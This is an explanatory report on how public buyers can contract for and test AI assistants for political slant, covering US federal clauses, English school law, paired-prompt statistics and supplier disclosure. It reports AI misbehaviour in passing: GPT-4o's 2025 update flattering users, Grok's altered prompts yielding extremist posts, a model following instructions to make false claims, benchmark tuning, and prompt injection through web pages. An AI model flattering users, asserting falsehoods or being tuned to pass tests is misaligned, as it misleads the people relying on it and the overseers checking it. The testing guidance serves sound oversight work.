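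GSA's clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to them on request. The government also keeps the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. It may therefore test a model for neutrality even though the supplier hasn't promised that the model is neutral.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the final version of the clause. The headline quotes Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned that agencies were losing their bargaining power. She noted that GSA is limited in what it can do while the order stands, but said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". A GSA spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations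 and make the clause more commercially workable.

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias but objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said "could mean very different things to different people". An administration might use the phrase to label content it dislikes as ideological and then refuse to work with the supplier.

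Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on civil liberties online, considered the shorter clause much less harmful. But he thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly and pressure a supplier. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but said other parts of the clause could still keep technology companies from selling to the government.

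The critics are right that vague wording gives officials power over suppliers, but removing it also creates a problem. The administration's concern about hidden agendas in a product that millions of people use is reasonable, and the October clause gives an agency little to cite if a supplier builds one into answers on moral questions. The Energy Department's promise about default behaviour works better than either the June draft or the October clause, because an agency can check it from the answers alone and it protects every political side.

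### An older duty: political balance in English schools

England has placed similar duties on schools for decades. The Education Act 1996 carried over rules from 1986. Section 406 of the Act requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up at school. These sections apply to schools that local authorities maintain, and separate rules place similar duties on academies and private schools.

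Section 406 resembles the ban on partisan design in the US order, except that it concerns what a teacher promotes and doesn't require proof of a hidden intention. Section 407 also requires schools to present opposing views, which nothing in the federal wording does. A teacher who refused to discuss abortion after it came up in class would not be promoting a side, but would not be giving pupils a balanced presentation either.

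A court had to interpret these words in 2007, after the government sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools and Stuart Dimmock, a school governor in Kent, sued. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills*, Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided and decided that the film promoted partisan political views. He also identified nine points on which it departed from mainstream science. But he allowed schools to show it because the government had agreed to revise its guidance so that teachers could put the film in context. He reasoned that a school could present a one-sided work without promoting it, and that "balanced" meant fair and dispassionate rather than giving each side equal time.

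The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) applies the same approach to current disputes, and its treatment of climate change is more precise than any of the American clauses. Teaching the scientific evidence is not teaching a political issue, so schools need not balance it with unfounded claims that humans are not changing the climate. What governments should do about climate change may well be a political issue, and schools should present different views on it. A contract for an AI tutor could adopt this division almost unchanged, requiring accuracy on the factual part of a topic and balance on the political part.

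The handgun essay would also be acceptable in an English classroom as debate practice, provided that pupils heard the other side. A teacher who sees the same pupils the following week can set the opposite essay then, but an assistant cannot count on a second conversation. A buyer that wants this kind of balance must decide whether the assistant should add a short note to a one-sided essay or leave the other side to the teacher.

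English law also leaves much to teachers' judgement, because teachers know their pupils' ages and can see when a class has misunderstood. An assistant has only the conversation and its instructions, so its contract has to specify more in advance. A school in England that buys an AI tutor would probably remain responsible for what the tutor tells pupils, since section 407 covers political issues that come to their attention at school, whether a teacher or a machine raises them. A head teacher therefore has good reason to want the supplier's promise to match the school's own duty. If the supplier promised only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, the duty to present opposing views would remain entirely with the school.

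## How a buyer can test an assistant for political slant

A contract term about an assistant's default behavior is useful only if someone can show how the assistant actually behaves. A single bad answer rarely establishes political slant, because the assistant may treat the other side just as badly. A paired-prompt test checks this by comparing the assistant's answers to matching requests from opposing sides.

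### Running a paired-prompt test

The buyer first chooses topics. A school would take most of them from its curriculum and the questions its pupils ask, and a benefits office from the programmes it runs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. A test made up of questions about candidates would therefore miss most of what the buyer needs to check.

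For each topic, the buyer writes two requests that differ only in political side, such as a persuasive essay for a handgun ban and one against it. The requests have to match in tone, because if one is polite and the other furious, the test partly measures how the assistant reacts to anger. The buyer should also vary the task, because an assistant that explains both sides of a tax debate fairly may still write better jokes about one party. Settled facts, such as the human role in climate change, belong in a separate accuracy test.

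The tester then runs the requests on the product people will use, with its system prompt, filters and connected documents switched on. Each request needs a new conversation, because earlier answers may influence later ones. The tester can also send some requests twice, unchanged, to estimate how much the assistant's answers vary by chance.

Graders read each pair and decide whether the two answers are about equally good or one is better. At three minutes a pair, 1,000 pairs would take one person 50 hours, so most testers now use another AI model as the grader. A sensible compromise is for a model to grade every pair and for people to check a random sample, plus every pair the model marked as uneven. Graders should see some pairs in reverse order, in case they favor the answer they read first.

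The final report should give the number of pairs, the share that were uneven, which side each uneven pair favoured, and how often the assistant refused. It also has to identify the product's exact version and settings.

### Inconsistency and slant

Suppose a district gives an AI tutor 1,000 pairs of prompts and graders find the answers to 70 pairs uneven, a rate of 7 percent. A different 1,000 pairs would have given a slightly different rate. The usual margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5.4 and 8.6 percent.

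This rate measures inconsistency, or how often the tutor helps one side better than the other, whereas slant is a tendency to favour the same side. Suppose the tutor favoured one side in 48 of the 70 uneven pairs and the other in 22. If it had no slant, it would be equally likely to favour either side in each uneven pair, so the district would expect about 35 for each side, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. The count of 48 is about three standard deviations above that. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the tutor almost certainly has a slant.

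| Invented tutor | Pairs tested | Uneven | Split between the sides | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 70 | 48–22 | Fairly consistent, but slanted |
| B | 1,000 | 140 | 70–70 | Less consistent, with no overall slant |
| C | 100 | 7 | 5–2 | Too few pairs to tell |

Tutor B is the worse product in one sense, because its pupils get uneven help twice as often. But its 70–70 total gives the district little evidence that it has breached a contract that forbids a systematic lean. The tutor might favour the left in every abortion pair and the right in every gun pair with the same total, so the district also needs the results by topic.

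A fair coin would produce tutor C's split, or a more uneven one, almost half the time. A test of 100 pairs can detect only a large slant. A test of 1,000 pairs may have a similar problem if it covers only 100 topics, with ten pairs each. If the tutor treats all ten pairs on a topic alike, the district has in effect made 100 observations, and the margin of error grows from 1.6 points to about five.

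A slant can be clear but small. In a test of 1,000 pairs, Tutor A favoured one side in 26 more pairs than the other. The district should decide as a matter of policy how much slant is acceptable before it sees any scores.

### From questionnaires to realistic requests

Researchers used to give models political questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass test, which places respondents on a map based on whether they agree with a series of statements. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that such results were unreliable. A model's answers changed depending on how the researchers forced it to choose, how they worded the questions, and whether it could answer in its own words. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow part of everyday use.

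People still run such tests. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one participant pointed out that GPT-5.6 scored farthest left of the models on a questionnaire, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. In the participant's view, forced answers reveal a model's underlying tendencies, while users experience how well the model compensates for them.

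Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, describes an October 2026 test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the studio had used a developer interface and that the results did not reflect ChatGPT.

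The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit from Princeton, gives the reply some support. It had people ask for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, and its judges found an outright recommendation in two of 576 answers. But a firm that builds a school tutor usually works through a developer interface, without ChatGPT's own instructions, so the forced-choice result may be closer to what a pupil could get by insisting. A buyer could reasonably include a few forced-choice requests as a stress test, as long as it keeps them out of the main score.

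### What the developers measured

For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five ranged from an emotionally charged liberal version to an equally charged conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle. They were not mirror images, so OpenAI did not compare them in pairs. Instead, a version of GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults:

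- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

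OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If political conversations were as common in ChatGPT as Anthropic found them to be in Claude, fewer than one in about 575 political answers would be biased, which is still a low rate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 97 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs as even-handed, 96 percent of Grok 4's, 95 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's, 94 percent of its own, 89 percent of GPT-5's and 66 percent of those from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt while the others had theirs, so the conditions were not quite equal.

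The same test measured how often answers acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 35 percent. A model can score low on this measure but high on even-handedness, because writing a one-sided essay for anyone who asks treats both sides alike. A school that wants its tutor to present several views should look at this measure first.

Anthropic's headline score doesn't show the direction of any slant. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader decides whether one answer in a pair is better or the two are similarly helpful, and the score counts only the "similar" verdicts. In the invented example, the district would learn that 70 pairs were uneven, but not that they split 48 to 22. Anthropic has published the questions and grading instructions, so a buyer can rerun the test and count how many verdicts favor each side.

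Newer Claude models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives results from September on the same 1,350 pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness and refused 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent and 5.1 percent for Mythos 5. The gain in even-handedness came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user.

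The most recent figures have weaker support. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a site that describes itself as machine-run, reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99 percent in October. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind those scores. It ran its own 36 pairs on Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but also with a much worse one, since even 36 out of 36 cannot rule out a true uneven rate of 8 percent.

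### What outside researchers measured

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. They saw the second-largest slant, also to the left, in models from Elon Musk's xAI. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

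This method catches one-sided answers that a paired test can miss. When asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing it and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. The question has no opposite, so a paired test would have no second answer to compare. A buyer should therefore add some open questions to its pairs. Harrison reports that Hall acknowledges two limitations: people may perceive a correct answer as slanted, and such surveys cost too much to repeat regularly. The models in this survey are also long out of date.

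*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) covers six newer models, 107 issues and 77 writing tasks, from analyses to social media posts. It classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral on each issue, then compared them with the parties' positions in Sweden's 2026 election. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle and favoured no party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. These results are relative to the middle of Swedish politics, and the same texts could read as left-wing in Texas.

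The Princeton audit found a slant that depends on the user. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions twice with memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer without being told which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The shift is small and the Algorithms+Elections Project calls its analysis preliminary, but a tester with a new account would not see it. A school can avoid the problem by having the supplier turn memory off.

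### How a good score can mislead

Any score is an average over a list of topics, so whoever writes the list influences the result. OpenAI took its topics from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as gender roles. Anthropic gave every pair of prompts equal weight and noted that an ideal test might give more weight to the issues the public cares about most. A model that slants only on gender will score very well if only three of the 150 topics are about gender. A school board could ask its Republican and Democratic members for 75 topics each and let each group object to the other's wording.

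Graders can be slanted too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to classify news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2 percent of far-right ones. A grader that makes these errors could misjudge which way an assistant leans.

Adding a second model as a grader helps less than it seems to. In Anthropic's check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, and two graders that passed every pair without reading it would always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two models scored 0.55, which is moderate. They may also share a political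 lean learned from similar text, so the human checkers should include people of different politics.

Buyers should not demand a perfect score. Anthropic's grader considers the strength of the evidence in each answer, and on some policy questions one side has better evidence, so an honest assistant will write a stronger essay for that side. Whether an assistant met a 99 percent requirement would also depend heavily on the choice of grader.

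An assistant that refuses everything treats both sides alike, so two refusals can count as an even-handed pair. Vague answers can pass too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 graded as passing and Claude graded as failing, in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree. The buyer should put refusals and empty answers in a separate category, and check whether the assistant refuses one side's requests more often.

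Suppliers can also train for the test. Anthropic's questions are public, and OpenAI wrote that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Developers ought to fix the faults they find, so neither company is cheating. But when a score rises on the same 1,350 pairs, an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones. The test also hardly separates models once several of them score 98 or 99 percent. A buyer needs pairs that the supplier has not seen, and has to replace some of them after each test, because running it on the supplier's servers may reveal the questions.

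The largest gap is between the model a developer tests and the product a school gets. Anthropic publishes scores for Claude.ai, its consumer product, which only adults may use. A school's tutor would have a different system prompt, and customers who build on Anthropic's models do not have to follow its standards for political answers and can configure Claude to reflect their own views. According to the Anthropic system card, Mythos 5.1 is also more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that tells it to make a false claim it treats as fairly harmless. A careless line in a district's own instructions could therefore introduce slant even if the tested model scored well.

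OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, and Anthropic's 2025 test judged only the first answer in a conversation, so both tests miss things that matter in a real product. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises NewsGuard's audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. NewsGuard found that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard rates news sources and sells labels for unreliable ones, so it has an interest in the problem. If a tutor can search the web, the school has to test it with search on.

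### Who should run the test

The Energy Department's clause, which carries out OMB's neutrality memorandum, makes the contractor responsible for testing. Under paragraph (c)(2), the contractor must conduct and periodically update evaluations designed to detect systematic ideological, demographic or viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs "where feasible". It must give the government summary results on request.

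The paragraph is unclear about who writes the questions. "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" could mean that the supplier writes them and the department approves them, or that the department writes them itself. The department should choose one reading, preferably the second, because the first lets the supplier write its own test. It should also ask for every answer and grade instead of a summary, because an official who receives only a score of 93 percent cannot tell which side the other 7 percent favoured.

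GSA's October 2026 clause lets the government do its own testing. Will reported that the automated assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors the government chooses, as well as ideological content. An agency without the staff or the interest may never test. One that does can keep its questions secret so that suppliers can't train for them, but an official could also pick topics to get the result he wants. Publishing the method in advance and the questions afterwards would make that harder.

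Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the government can't leave testing to the firms that benefit from the results. She says companies can tune their systems to do well on popular benchmarks while problems persist in real use. She also points out that OMB's general purchasing memorandum of April 2025 requires independent evaluation, but that its neutrality memorandum doesn't mention it for LLMs. The more than 20 procurement professionals she interviewed all wanted robust, independent evaluations.

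Suppliers that test their own models have a conflict of interest, though the published tests don't look rigged. Anthropic's test ranked two competitors above its own models, and anyone can repeat it. The more practical problem is that each supplier chooses its own definition of bias. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models in OpenAI's evaluation but came fifth of six in Anthropic's. Both results can be true, but a district can't compare bids on bias if it lets each bidder choose the test.

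Independent testers also have limits. University researchers may not publish in time for a contract decision, and a government tester answers to politicians who may care about the result. It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Suppliers can run the public tests and hand over the full results. A state education department or a group of districts can keep a private set of about 1,000 pairs, approved by people from both parties, and run it on each product offered. Each district can then run about 100 of those pairs on its own configured version of the tutor. A test that small won't detect a slight lean, but it should reveal a badly set filter or system prompt.

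## What suppliers must disclose, before and after a change

A test can show that an assistant is slanted, but not which of its layers causes the slant, and the next version may behave differently. A buyer therefore needs information from the supplier before signing the contract and again whenever the product changes.

### The two federal levels of disclosure

The appendix to M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on neutrality, has a minimum level of disclosure and an enhanced one. Whenever agencies invite offers for an LLM, they must request four things:

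- an acceptable use policy, usually the developer's, which sets out what customers may do with the product
- a model card, or a similar card for the whole system or its data
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides
- a way for users to tell the supplier about answers that violate the Unbiased AI Principles

The use policy can rule out a product at once, for instance if a school learns that it is for adults only. The card describes how well the underlying model performs and where its developer expects problems, though it may not cover what a supplier has since built on top. The guides help the buyer estimate how much training staff will need. The buyer also learns which feedback channel will receive reports, and OMB accepts a general inbox.

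The law firm alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) points out that many developers already publish some of this. The minimum also omits much of what a buyer worried about slant would want. An agency could receive all four items without learning that a supplier had instructed its assistant to steer users away from abortion. Yet the same appendix requires agencies to obtain enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, and these documents alone will rarely be enough.

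The enhanced level is optional. An agency may ask for more depending on how it plans to use the model, and OMB suggests that assistants for the public may need the enhanced level. The extra requests should concern actions that relate directly to the principles.

| What the agency can ask about | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Training steps that affect accuracy | Whether the developer trained the model to rely on evidence |
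| System prompts | What the model's instructions are for uncertain or disputed questions |
| Filters | Which subjects the product blocks, and whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) | Whether anyone keeps looking for biased answers |
| Training or development outside the United States | What kind of work took place, and in which country |
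| Changes made to satisfy other governments' rules | Whether a restriction written for another place also affects American users |
| Bias tests and their methods | The scores, and whether the test could have detected the slant the buyer cares about |
| Scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Whether the model gets worse when a question is unclear |
| Controls and comparison tools | What the agency can adjust or check for itself |
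| Changes by a supplier that is not the developer | Which instructions, filters or extra training the supplier added |

A developer's location is a weak clue to its model's political slant. A company with a research office in London would have to list it, but the agency would learn almost nothing about the model's answers. Changes made for another government matter more. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to satisfy that rule may avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 wherever its users live.

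OMB asks only about rules from governments other than the US federal government. If federal officials persuaded a developer to change how its model discusses vaccines, a supplier could answer truthfully without mentioning the change. A state or school district that copies OMB's list should ask about changes made for any government, including the federal one.

### Why the list leaves out model weights

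Model weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns a question into an answer. OMB classes them as sensitive technical data and tells agencies to avoid demanding them where practicable. Anyone with a copy could run the model without paying for it and could train away its safeguards. An official looking for slant would find it far easier to question the assistant and would learn little from the weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a list of opinions.

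A buyer's one use for a copy of the weights is to preserve the exact model after the developer retires it. A public body that wants this can choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own computers.

### When the seller does not hold the information

Suppose a district buys a reading tutor from a small company that builds on a large developer's model. The company can show the district its own system prompt and filters, and it can forward the developer's public model card. It probably can't describe the model's later training in detail, and the developer has no contract with the district. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a third party, the available information depends on the developer's willingness to collaborate.

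The Energy Department's clause covers part of this. If the government asks, a contractor that builds on someone else's model must report its own modifications and explain how it expects them to affect the model's behaviour, bias or risks. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. In principle that includes the developer, but a small integrator has little power to make a large developer accept such terms.

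According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA's June 2026 draft set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The final clause removed those roles. According to Wiley's alert, a "subcontractor" is now a firm that supplies something for the contract and also handles government data. Nvidia, the chip company, had argued for this approach in a comment quoted by Will, saying that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

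That principle works well for data security, which is most of what the GSA clause is about, but less well for disclosure. If an integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer never handles government data. The developer still knows more than anyone about how the model was trained, but the clause doesn't require it to explain.

A buyer can reduce the problem by using the solicitation to require bidders to state, for each item on its list, whether they have the information, whether the developer has agreed in writing to provide it, or whether nobody will. The buyer can also let the developer send it confidential documents directly, so that the reseller never sees them. Missing information need not disqualify a bid, since the buyer can test more heavily where it knows less. But a bidder's promise that a model is neutral gives the buyer little assurance if the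 bidder can't obtain any information about how the developer trained it.

### European, British and local American versions

The European Union's model contract clauses also cover what a supplier tells a public body. They come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for everything else. The EU's AI Act treats systems that grade pupils or decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, but an assistant that only answers general questions would usually need just the light version. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists what suppliers must provide under the light version, including technical documentation, user instructions and the ability to log what the system does. The full version also requires suppliers to help explain individual results and lets the public body enter the system in a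 public register.

The clauses are voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a work in progress and does not reflect the Commission's official position. In May 2026, an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), still described the light version as a working document from February 2025. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update "really minor" and complained that the official commentary barely explains how to apply the clauses. The clauses are a reasonable starting point for a lawyer, but a buyer of an assistant should add the system prompt to the list by name, since they were written for AI of every kind.

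Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the public body itself publishes a record of each tool, with a short explanation for general readers and a longer technical section on the supplier, the data, the human oversight and the risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. A chatbot on a benefits website therefore needs a record, but an assistant that only helps officials draft emails generally doesn't.

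Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records were public that January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. Departments have published more since. A department can't complete the technical part of a record without the supplier's help, so its contract has to require that help.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, uses a simpler approach, a short form called the AI FactSheet that the supplier completes. The form covers the training and test data, performance, bias, the conditions in which the system works badly, and how the supplier updates it. San José publishes completed sheets from its own suppliers, so the public can read the same document as the buyer. Several hundred agencies had joined the coalition by 2025, but members do not have to use the form, so membership is a poor guide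 to how many contracts include one.

The FactSheet is probably the best of these for a small school district to start with, because a supplier can fill it in once and give it to every customer. But it describes AI systems in general, so the district would need to add the system prompt, the filters and the results of a political bias test from OMB's enhanced list.

### Who should be able to read the instructions

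Under M-26-04, suppliers give information to agencies, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish it. A supplier relying on the executive order's exception for visible ideological judgments therefore has to show users its instructions as well.

The public has a good claim to read the instructions given to an assistant the state buys, because they are the closest equivalent to a textbook that parents can read in advance. Publishing them also lets a district that can't afford its own review learn from what a larger one has published, and lets critics from both parties catch loaded sentences that a purchasing officer missed.

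Suppliers have reasons to object to disclosure. A tutoring company may spend months writing instructions that make a general model teach well, and a competitor could copy them in seconds. Disclosing a list of blocked phrases helps people evade the filter, and a prompt may describe the records systems an assistant can reach. GSA's June draft addressed the commercial concern with an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

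These objections justify withholding some of the text but not all of it. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025, so a company can evidently survive publishing them. Secrecy is also unreliable because users often get an assistant to repeat its instructions, so a product that depends on a hidden prompt for security is weak.

A sensible contract would require the supplier to give the buyer the whole prompt in confidence and to publish every instruction about contested subjects, refusals and the user's political views, with the date of the last change. The supplier could keep its teaching methods and exact filter lists private. The parties should agree on this division before the award, or the supplier may later call the whole prompt a trade secret. A district that writes its own instructions has no supplier's secrets to protect,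 so it should publish the instructions, apart from any security details.

### Why an approval goes out of date

Three incidents from 2025 show how quickly a review can go out of date. On May 14, Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, began answering unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor its answers around the clock.

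In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had put outdated instructions into use for 16 hours. These included orders to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The underlying language model had not changed. People can read an instruction and still misjudge how a model will respond to it. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts, and this did not prevent the failure.

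On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

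The flattering model might also have passed a paired-prompt test, since an assistant that agrees with everyone treats both sides alike. To detect this fault, a buyer has to ask the same factual question while posing as several users who state different opinions, and check whether the facts in the answers change.

All three incidents happened in consumer products, and a government version of the same assistant might not have been affected. But any supplier could make similar changes, and none of these came with a new product name that would have alerted a buyer. Updates can also be frequent, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

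### Notice of a change

GSA's October 2026 clause requires the contractor to report certain material changes within seven calendar days. Will reports that these are changes that materially increase bias, weaken the safeguards or limits on the model's behaviour, or reduce its truthfulness or performance. According to technology writer Law Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found.

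The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose a developer updates a model on September 1 and the contractor discovers on September 20 that the new version treats one party's supporters worse. The notice is due on September 27, after staff have used the worse version for almost four weeks. A contractor that never looks for bias may never have anything to report. The contractor also doesn't have to report a change it considers harmless, even if the buyer would disagree.

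According to Parker Poe (2026), the June draft would have required suppliers to give buyers at least 30 days' written notice before switching model providers, reducing data protection or modifying the model to satisfy a foreign government. Neither Will nor Zava mentions an equivalent in the October clause.

Paragraph (d)(3) of the Energy Department's clause requires the contractor to announce in advance any material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation that are reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. It sets no minimum notice period, so a supplier could comply by sending an email the evening before. It also omits system prompts, although paragraph (f)(1) lets the government ask to see them. A supplier that changed its system prompt as xAI did could argue that it had altered neither a safety policy nor a moderation setting.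 The department should add system prompts to the list and require at least, say, 30 days' notice, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

Under paragraph (f)(2), the contractor must also verify each year that the system still complies, or more often if the government specifies. The contractor gives the department a summary only on request. With several updates a year, an annual check could miss most of the versions people used.

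### Time to try the replacement

A warning is of limited use if the buyer can't try the new model before it arrives. Under paragraph (i) of the GSA clause, as Zava describes it, a contractor that plans to replace or discontinue a model must use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, an agency can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. A developer cannot list every answer that a new model will change, so this comparison is the closest an assistant's buyer can get to the list of edits that Texas received for Bluebonnet.

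Resellers again have to offer less. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. A reseller that received the notice that day would have had until October 7 to tell its customers, leaving them 54 days to test a replacement and move. That is workable for a federal agency but awkward for a school, which would have to change AI tutors in the middle of a term.

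### Freezing a version

A buyer can avoid most surprises from new models by requiring a fixed version. Developers already offer business customers dated releases whose weights stay the same. The Claude version in the example above had the date September 29, 2025 in its name, so it lasted about 14 months.

A fixed version covers only the model. The supplier can still edit the system prompt, adjust a filter or add web search, and the district can replace its connected documents. The model did not change in either Grok incident, so a contract that promises "no changes" should list each of these other layers too.

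Freezing a model also has drawbacks. People keep finding new ways to get around a model's safeguards, such as hiding instructions in a web page or document that the assistant will read. Developers train newer models to resist these attacks, but a frozen model doesn't get that training. Suppliers can add an outside filter, but it stops only some attacks and is itself a change to the product. The software around the model also needs security updates, and a sensible contract would allow them.

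A buyer who freezes a model version may also keep its faults. A buyer who stayed with Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, would have missed the gain in political even-handedness that came with Mythos 5.1. A frozen model's knowledge also becomes outdated, so a civics tutor may name a former governor as the current one unless someone supplies an up-to-date source. When the developer retires the version, the buyer must adapt to all the accumulated changes at once.

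For schools, a reasonable compromise is to keep the same model for the school year and schedule any replacement for the summer. The supplier would still make urgent security fixes and report them immediately, and the district would repeat its main tests after each one. Before signing, the district should check that the supplier doesn't plan to retire the model before the school year ends.

### Automatic retesting

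A buyer can also check for changes by sending the assistant the same questions every day and comparing the answers over time. According to Zava, the GSA clause gives the government the right to test the system as the government's own users receive it. Paragraph (j) requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Without such a term, the product may have only a chat window and no practical way to submit hundreds of questions.

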